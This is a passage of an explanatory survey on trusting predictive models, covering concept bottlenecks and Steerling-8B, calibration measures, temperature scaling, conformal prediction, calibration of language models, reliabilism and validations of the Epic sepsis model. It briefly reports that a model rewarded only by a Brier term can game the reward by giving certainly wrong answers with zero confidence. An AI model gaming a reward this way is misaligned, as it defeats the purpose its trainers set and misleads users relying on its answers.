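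One compromise is to use rules for the easy cases and a black box for the rest. Jabbar Zare and colleagues reproduce a hybrid with three such rules, one of which predicts no new offence for people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes. Everyone the rules don't cover is passed to a black box. This can recover accuracy, but in their experiments some demographic groups got mostly readable decisions while others mostly got the black box. Limiting this gap during training reduced it considerably and lowered accuracy only slightly.

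Rudin concedes that readable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies can earn less from a model that anyone can copy. She suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well readable models do on the same task. People would then at least have a measurement for each use instead of a general argument about accuracy.

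### Concept bottlenecks

Scoring systems need features that mean something to a person, such as income rather than a single pixel. A concept bottleneck model supplies such features by using a neural network to estimate which of a list of named concepts are present. A second stage then predicts the answer from those concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) gives the example of recognising a cat from concepts such as whiskers and a tail. If the second stage is a weighted sum, a person can read it like a scoring table. They can also correct a concept that the network got wrong and see how the answer changes.

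The second stage receives only the concepts, so a short list can make the model less accurate. Builders often add a side channel that gives the second stage other information, but then the concepts no longer fully explain the answer.

The concepts themselves can also carry unintended information, which researchers call leakage. The first stage usually passes on probabilities, and the second stage may learn that a whiskers score of 0.71 instead of 0.70 reveals something unrelated to whiskers. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that plain yes-or-no concepts leak much less but make the model considerably less accurate. According to *Concept Flow Models* (2026), the risk of leakage rises with the number of concepts.

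Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model often needs some leakage. He argues that leakage can be harmless if people can still correct the concepts and get sensible results. This supports using the concepts to control the model, but a person who reads "whiskers" as the reason for a prediction could still be misled.

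### Steerling-8B

Until recently, concept bottlenecks were small models with short lists of concepts. In 2026 the company Guide Labs built one into Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they made it.

To make a list of concepts, the team first had a language model tag 44 million passages of text. Their software grouped the tags into about 33,000 concepts, each with a name and a short description. The team then trained another model to label the whole training text with these concepts.

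A language model normally turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, h, from which its last layer computes a score for every possible next word or piece of a word. Steerling-8B splits h into three parts before the last layer:

h = k + u + r

Here k is a weighted sum of named concepts, u is a weighted sum of concepts that the model learned without names, and r is whatever remains. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of a possible word y splits in the same way:

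score(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + r·W(y)

where W(y) is the last layer's weights for that word. Each concept's contribution is an exact part of the calculation, unlike a LIME weight. To keep the sum manageable, the finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position. That is still far more than the five rows of the loan table.

To measure how much the concept module worsens predictions, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it, using amounts of computing that ranged over a factor of about a thousand. They tested ordinary language models, which write from left to right, and diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in hidden words a block at a time. In both cases, the module slightly raised prediction error for a given amount of computing, and the effect stayed roughly the same size at every scale.

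Part of this trend arises simply because the concept list is the same length for every model, so the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with ten million but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks as models grow. When the team used the small models to forecast Steerling-8B's error, they predicted 2.61, and the actual error was slightly worse at 2.72.

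The team compared the full-size model, Steerling-8B, with models of similar size from other organisations. The base model has only learned to fill in text, while the instruction-tuned version has also learned to follow requests.

| Average benchmark score | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Range of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.6 | 57.8 | 48.2 to 67.3 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 33.6 | 45.4 | 27.9 to 55.4 |

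The base model is about 10% below the average of its peers, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people use, is about 26% below. Since the other models had more training and different data, we can't tell from the table how much of either gap comes from the concepts. The peers also date from 2023 to 2025, so we don't know from this comparison whether the method would work for the strongest models of late 2026.

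### What the concepts leave out

A concept's name is useful only if it describes what the concept does in the model. Madsen and colleagues showed nine participants words typical of the passages with a given concept, and in 55% of responses the participants judged that the words formed a recognisable idea. In a second round, participants rated how well different names fitted such words. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less.

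This shows that the names suit the training text, but not that the model's number for "sports" measures only sports. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that such a number could also carry hidden information about gender. To limit this, they often replaced the model's guesses with the correct labels early in training, so that later layers couldn't come to depend on hidden signals.

A more direct test is to strengthen a concept inside the model and see what it writes. A language model rated the presence of the chosen concept in the text on a scale from 0 to 2. The average rating was 0.03 without this intervention and 1.07 with it. Many names therefore correspond to real effects, but roughly a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. Further training, partly aimed at this task, raised the average to 1.25.

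Some of the output also bypasses the concepts. In the base model, named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the size of the contributions to a word's score, and the remainder r accounts for the other 12%. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B*, reports that removing r made little difference on several benchmarks. But in smaller trial models, Madsen and colleagues found that leaving r out reduced capability enough that they decided to keep r.

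The 88% figure doesn't show how much passes through named concepts. The model has about 100,000 unnamed concepts, three times as many as named ones. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that the company identifies them after training by looking at the words each one makes more likely. For output that passes through these concepts, a reader must again rely on a post-hoc explanation.

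A person also can't read how the model decides that a concept is present. That decision depends on billions of parameters, and tracing it would take the same internal analysis that researchers apply to ordinary language models. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. In the loan example, it is as if the officer could read the scoring table but a black box had filled in the applicant's income and debts.

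## Stating how likely a prediction is to be right

A loan officer who can't follow how a model reached its prediction of 0.70 can still ask how far to rely on it. For someone with one decision to make, the chance that the prediction is right often matters more than what led the model to it. SHAP gives the same explanation for every applicant with this income and debt ratio, whether or not they will default.

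Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use two hypothetical models that are each right 90% of the time to show why a model's confidence, its stated probability of being right, matters. If one model's confidence is lower when it is wrong, its users know which answers to check. If the other model's confidence is always the same, its users can't use it to tell mistakes from correct answers.

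A probability doesn't show what has gone wrong, though. The newsgroup classifier classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, so an average confidence of 94% would have looked accurate. If it had stayed that confident on the web pages, where it was right only 57.3% of the time, its confidence would have been badly misleading and would not have revealed that the message headers were the problem.

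### Calibration and ranking

Model calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predictions prove right. If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. Two common measures are the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE), and lower is better for both:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − average confidence_b |

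N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the confidence of prediction i, and yᵢ is 1 if that prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. To compute the ECE, the analyst sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, and n_b is the number of predictions in group b.

Suppose a lender tests three models on ten past loans, seven of which the borrowers repaid. Every model gives every borrower a repayment probability above 0.5, so each predicts repayment all ten times and is 70% accurate.

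- Model A gives 0.90 to five borrowers, of whom four repaid, and 0.60 to the other five, of whom three repaid.
- Model B gives everyone 0.70.
- Model C gives 0.95 to the seven who repaid and 0.85 to the three who defaulted.

For model A, the squared errors add up to 0.85 in the 0.90 group and 1.20 in the 0.60 group, so the Brier score is 2.05 / 10 = 0.205. The 0.90 group was right 80% of the time, which is a gap of 0.10. The 0.60 group has no gap, so the ECE is 0.05.

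| | Brier score | ECE | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.205 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 0.210 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 0.219 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The last column, which researchers call AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Model B is perfectly calibrated on these loans, but its confidence scores are no use for choosing between borrowers. Model C's confidence is far too high for the three borrowers who defaulted, but it still ranks everyone who repaid above them.

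Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful than calibration once a model is deployed, but that seems to depend on what the model is used for. A lender with enough money for seven loans would do best with model C, while one that sets interest rates needs calibrated probabilities.

The ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the predictions. Putting all of model C's predictions into one group from 0.80 to 1.00 would lower its ECE from 0.29 to 0.22. The Brier score needs no groups, and it rewards honest figures. If a prediction's true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected Brier score is

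p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term disappears only when q equals p. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

### Temperature scaling

Neural networks became more accurate in the 2010s, but their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests this happened because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

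Guo and colleagues recommend a simple repair called temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score z for each possible label and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T first:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The developers choose the T that best fits the outcomes in a set of held-out records. With two labels, the new odds are the T-th root of the old odds. If T is 2, a confidence of 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1), and 0.60 becomes 0.55.

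On a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, this lowered one network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.49% because it fitted the quirks of the held-out records.

Temperature scaling never changes which label is most probable, so it doesn't change accuracy. With two labels, it doesn't change the ranking of cases either, so it couldn't make model B useful. It also couldn't bring model C's 0.85 for the defaulters below 0.5. A T that suits the held-out records may not suit later cases. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison which found that both accuracy and calibration deteriorate under distribution shift, when the new cases differ from the ones used for testing.

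### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Split conformal prediction needs past cases that the model didn't see in training. Suppose the lender once approved nine applicants whatever their scores, to see what would happen, and now wants sets that leave out the true answer at most 20% of the time.

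1. For each past case, the lender calculates a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is the number of past cases and α is the error rate, so k = 10 × 0.8 = 8.
3. For a new applicant, it puts an outcome in the set if that outcome's score would be no higher than the threshold.

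| Model's probability of repaying | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | repaid | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | repaid | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | repaid | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | defaulted | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | repaid | 0.30 |
| 0.65 | repaid | 0.35 |
| 0.45 | defaulted | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | defaulted | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | defaulted | 0.75 |

The eighth smallest score is 0.60, so an outcome is included in the set if its probability is at least 0.40. The applicant with a 0.70 probability of repaying has a 0.30 probability of defaulting, so the set contains only "repay". Another applicant has probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so the set contains both "repay" and "default", which means the model can't rule out either outcome at this error rate.

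The reasoning behind the threshold is short. If the new applicant comes from the same population as the nine old ones, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. In eight of those ten places, it is no higher than the eighth smallest old score, and the set contains the true outcome. In general,

P(the set contains the true outcome) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any model, however bad. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes the method as making no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. But a bad model produces unhelpful sets. If a model gave everybody 0.50, every set would contain both outcomes, so it would always be right but would give the officer no information.

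The 80% guarantee is an average over all applicants, so it doesn't apply to each applicant individually, or even to the group who get a single outcome. A set with both outcomes can't be wrong, so if half of the applicants got both, the single-outcome sets could be wrong 40% of the time and 80% of all sets would still be right.

The average can also hide errors concentrated in one group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine sets that are always right for group A, which makes up 90% of people, and always wrong for group B. These sets are right 90% of the time overall. The lender can calculate a separate threshold for each group it knows about, but no method can guarantee the rate for every individual without further assumptions.

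Separate thresholds need enough past cases in each group. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, study this problem with plant photographs, where some of the 1,081 species have only a handful of pictures. A single threshold gives short lists that often leave out rare species, including threatened ones that botanists especially want to find. Setting a threshold for each species leaves out rare ones less often but makes the lists extremely long. At a 10% error rate, for example, every list has to include any species with eight or fewer past pictures. Ding and colleagues propose compromises between the two approaches, one of which weakens the guaranteed rate from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

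The guarantee also averages over the choice of past cases, and nine is very few. A formula from Angelopoulos and Bates implies that about one lender in five would draw nine cases that lead to a true rate below 70%. They suggest using about 1,000 cases, which usually gives a true rate between 88% and 92% at a 10% error rate.

Finally, the new cases have to resemble the past ones. A recession could make them differ, and so could the lender's own rules. If the lender had used only borrowers who passed its usual threshold, the nine cases would have been weak evidence about the applicants it normally refuses.

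### Passing hard cases to a person

Software can use a model's confidence to decide when to abstain. The simplest rule is to act on predictions above some confidence and pass the rest to a person. A prediction set with two outcomes can also trigger the handover. Guo and colleagues suggest that when a network's confidence is low, a diagnostic system should hand over to doctors and a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors.

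How well abstention works depends on how well a model's confidence scores rank its correct predictions above its wrong ones. If model A passes its five 0.60 cases to the officer, its accuracy rises from 70% on all the loans to 80% on those that remain. Model C could pass its three 0.85 cases to the officer and be right on all the others. Model B's scores give no basis for choosing which loans to pass to the officer.

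Calibration matters when a lender sets the threshold for review in advance. Suppose a review costs a fifth as much as a mistake and always catches the mistake. The lender then saves money, on average, by reviewing every case where the prediction's true chance of being right is below 0.80. Under that rule, Model C would send no cases for review because its confidence never falls below 0.85, and the lender would make all three bad loans.

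Human review helps only if the reviewer can do better than the model on the cases it refers to them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish between uncertainty that comes from the case itself and uncertainty that more knowledge would reduce. If two borrowers submit identical application forms, a loan officer who sees only the forms can't tell them apart any better than the model can. She may do better if she also knows that one of them changed jobs last week.

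### How well calibrated language models are

A language model's confidence can mean the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, a figure it writes when asked, or how sure its wording sounds. These can differ, and most users see only the text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the developers' reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For all nine, the developers gave results on dozens of benchmarks but did not report calibration.

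How decisive a model's reasoning sounds is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had a language model rate the decisiveness of other models' reasoning from 0 to 1. It rated a small DeepSeek model 0.67 on a set of reasoning problems where the DeepSeek model was right 64% of the time, and 0.68 on expert questions where it was right 6% of the time.

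Written figures are better, but uneven. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 original multiple-choice questions, kept private so that no model could have trained on them. They covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The study tested 15 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 to 4.6, and Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 generations. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that its answer was right.

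With four options, someone who guesses at random and states 25% every time gets an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that:

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55% |

All five were right more than twice as often as a guesser, but they were so overconfident when wrong that they scored worse than the guesser. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, weren't always better than older ones. None of the 15 is among the strongest models of late 2026.

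Some later models are well calibrated on particular tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June were overconfident at spotting AI-made faces, by up to 29 percentage points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 0.1 points above its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below.

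Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on simple questions about charts, where its stated confidence averaged 97.9% and it was right 97.1% of the time. On questions that required combining facts from several financial documents, it was right 82.9% of the time when it received only the relevant documents and 78.9% when it also received irrelevant ones. According to Sánchez, the models state the same confidence on such questions whether they are right or wrong. The audit had only 41 document questions, and Sánchez warns that several of its conclusions depend on how strictly one grades the answers.

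### Forecasts on open conjectures

Research mathematics is a harder test, because nobody knows the answers in advance. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, report an experiment with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. In August 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved spaces, and stated its chance of settling each one. It included only conjectures with a stated chance of at least 50%. It then worked on them for about three weeks.

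The researchers removed eight problems that someone had already solved and five with flawed statements. On the remaining 87, the mean stated chance of success was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, a success rate of 0.103. The team checked the proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% for every problem would have scored.

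The ranking score was nevertheless 0.714, so a problem that the model solved usually had a higher stated chance than one it didn't.

| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

This ranking would have helped a mathematician who could try only some of the problems. Of the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75%, four (24%) were solved, compared with 7% of the rest. But there were only nine successes, and some were linked because one argument settled two problems and another settled three. The ranking score is therefore less certain than its three decimal places suggest.

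The way the model chose the problems probably also exaggerates its overconfidence. Choosing problems that it rated at least 50% likely to be solved tends to favor those whose difficulty it underestimated. The experiment can't show how accurate its forecasts would be for problems that it rated as hopeless.

### How training changes calibration

Part of the overconfidence comes from how developers train language models. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models that have only learned to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Later training to follow instructions and please human raters makes calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. Most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

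Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, has the same problem if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write a confidence q after its answer, and use the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and an honest confidence.

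The c at the start is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a small model trained on the Brier term alone had an accuracy near zero and an ECE of 0.005.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on questions about short passages, some with the relevant passages missing. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets.

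| | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | ECE, other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward improved calibration on similar questions, mainly because the model was right more often, but worsened it on unfamiliar ones. The Brier term improved calibration on both and reduced accuracy only slightly. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

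Calibration training can also produce something like model B. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on mathematics problems. One gave a 30-billion-parameter model an ECE of 0.023 but a ranking score of 0.508, so its confidence was right on average but nearly useless for finding mistakes. In the paper's own method, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem before it reasons, and training compares that estimate with the share of its attempts that succeed. After reasoning, the model estimates how likely this particular answer is to be right. This method gave an ECE of 0.022 and a ranking score of 0.797.

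Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, offer an explanation for poor ranking. The three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, whether right or wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, so a model that almost never states low confidence has little chance to learn when it should. When the researchers applied the reward from Damani and colleagues to one of these models, its ECE fell but its ranking didn't improve.

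To fix this, they add a stage before reinforcement learning in which the model learns from examples with confidence figures spread evenly over the scale. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved both calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, with similar accuracy. They only tested models with at most 30 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much this training would help the largest models.

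## Relying on tested performance instead of explanations

A lender can check a model's calibration against past loans without knowing how the model works. Some philosophers and computer scientists think such evidence is enough to justify believing the model's predictions. In *Computational Beliefs*, Grindrod (2019) describes a driver who takes another route home because Google Maps reports a traffic jam. The driver can't understand the algorithm, but Grindrod considers the belief that there is a jam justified, partly because such algorithms can be reliable.

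### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know why the process works. Durán applies this to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. Durán and Nico Formanek defended an earlier version for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), using an espresso machine as their example. A good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck, but if the machine is reliable, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too.

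Durán means more by reliability than a good record. The algorithm must tend to produce true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that nobody has tried yet. He looks for evidence of this in three kinds of "reliability indicator":

- Technical performance, such as error rates, validation against real data and the way the developers collected that data.
- Scientific practice, meaning whether the algorithm draws on established theories and the knowledge of relevant experts.
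- Social scrutiny, meaning whether other researchers have debated, tested and replicated the results.

Durán's main example is a neural network from 2016 that sorted about 1,850 ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its AUROC, the ranking score from the previous section, was 0.954. When its makers retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result did not come from overfitting. Durán still denies that anyone would be justified in believing its outputs, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network has no connection to research on either.

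This makes the view more plausible but also more similar to competing views. Asking whether faces are a sensible basis for predicting crime means asking what information the model uses, though not how the model combines it. Durán also leaves open how to weigh the indicators when they conflict.

### Why understanding may be unnecessary

The philosopher Alex John London points out that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that where causal knowledge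 is incomplete, giving up accuracy for an explanation can hurt patients.

Comparing models to drugs also sets a high standard for models. Drug trials measure what happens to the patients who take the drug, whereas many models have only passed tests of whether their predictions come true. London accepts this, and wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks for which it has proved accurate, much as they approve drugs for specific conditions.

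A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was accurate for patients who would get that care, but using it to decide who could do without intensive care would have been dangerous. The researchers preferred a less accurate, readable model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. London recommends validating a model for the exact decision it will inform. In this case, though, the most direct test would be to withhold intensive care from people with asthma, which would be unethical.

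The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is only a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve them. For instance, a lender can look for discrimination by comparing error rates between groups, without explaining any single score.

Even the asthma problem can come to light without anyone opening the model. A doctor could enter the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and compare the results. Max Shen builds a general argument on this kind of access in *Trust in AI*, which distinguishes four levels:

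| Level | What the person has |
|---|---|
| 0 | No knowledge that the model exists |
| 1 | Knowledge of what goes in and comes out, with little chance to run it |
| 2 | The ability to run it at will on any data |
| 3 | Level 2, plus an understanding of how it works |

Shen argues that level 2 is enough. Trusting a model means expecting it to meet some stated requirement, and a person who can run it on relevant cases can measure whether it does. He also thinks level 2 is necessary for complicated models, since even programmers who can read their code still have to test it.

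The argument depends on the tester having the right cases to run. Shen concedes that finding them can take enormous effort, and that explanations sometimes help. If a feature attribution suggests that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon, a tester knows to try pictures of spoons without sauce. Most loan applicants don't have level 2 access, so they have to rely on tests by the lender or someone else.

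### How much a test can support

Suppose the lender uses a program to read incomes from payslips, and it makes no mistakes on 300 test payslips. It may still make mistakes on others. If its true error rate were 1%, the probability of reading all 300 correctly would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A higher error rate would make a perfect test even less likely, so the lender can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

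For n cases without an error, the limit comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if an algorithm makes no errors in 300 test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 1%. A single mistake among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Supporting an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

The rule applies only to independently drawn cases of the kind tested. If 30 of the 300 payslips were handwritten, the test supports an error rate below about 10% for handwritten ones. If none were in a foreign language, the test provides no evidence about the error rate on those. Conformal guarantees depend on a similar match between old and new cases.

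External validation, which tests a model on data from another place or period, can catch errors that a held-out test misses, as testing the newsgroup classifier on web pages did. According to *Trust in AI*, developers of early medical models often made the mistake of assuming that a model that did well at one hospital would work at another. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' judgement. This disagreement doesn't show who was right, but it means the program's American record couldn't settle the question.

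Stress tests use cases deliberately made difficult, such as rotated pictures or blurred payslips. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that small changes in an image's lighting or orientation can cause alarming mistakes. A stress test can reveal a weakness but not how often it will matter, because the tester chose the cases.

All these results can go out of date, so somebody has to keep measuring performance after release. Hatherley describes how a hospital's new record software might change the format of its data, or how a celebrity's diagnosis might bring in many more patients worried about a rare disease. Updating the model can help, but it also changes the model that people tested. Suppose the old version was right in 90 of 100 cases, and the new one corrects nine of its ten mistakes but makes six new ones. Accuracy rises to 93%, yet users who had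 learned when to distrust the old version will not expect the six new mistakes. The compatibility score measures the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In this example, it is 84 out of 90, or 93%.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that gave patients a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients with sepsis above those without it, of 0.76 to 0.83.

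*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold tested, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

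Much of the gap came from how each side measured success. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by detecting signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official clinical ones and left out scores from after a clinician had acted.

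Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 for external validations of this version. A follow-up study, which the university described in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

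In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Epic's own tests had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
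|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold, because Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan. The last column counts patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded these patients on Epic's advice, because the model's early scores are unreliable without that test. Catching 60% of the remaining cases in Michigan therefore means catching about 42% of all cases there.

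In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits in another health system. Clinicians didn't see the scores, so the scores couldn't affect treatment. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in training, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other standard definitions. Weekly checks over about five months found no decline.

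The same study shows how an overall figure can overstate a model's performance for some patients. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. About two-thirds of all visits were by people the emergency department sent home. Very few of them had sepsis, and it was easy to rank them below the sicker patients. The AUROC varied much less by race, at 0.88 for White patients and 0.92 for Black patients.

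This history is somewhat encouraging for reliabilists. Outside tests showed that the first model was poor and its replacement was better, without anyone having to explain individual scores. The first version was a logistic regression, while the second combines many decision trees and is harder to follow. However, local tuning may account for much of the improvement, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two types of model.

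But the Michigan results came three years after hospitals began using the first version of the model. In August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the model saves lives.

### New conditions and single cases

The main objection to relying on a model's record is that it describes other cases. Hatherley points out that a model may be more reliable than doctors across the whole population but less reliable in one town or for patients with a particular disease. It isn't obvious which comparison should count, so the advice to follow whichever is more reliable, the doctor or the model, gives no clear answer. Hatherley connects this with what Krishnan calls the reconciliation problem, which is how far a doctor should revise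 a judgement that conflicts with the output of a model that can't answer questions.

The loan officer has the same difficulty with the applicant who changed jobs last week. The lender could look only at past applicants who had just changed jobs, then only at those with a similar income and debt ratio. Each step makes the record more relevant but leaves fewer cases. With 30 cases and no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 10%. With three cases and no errors, it is above 60%.

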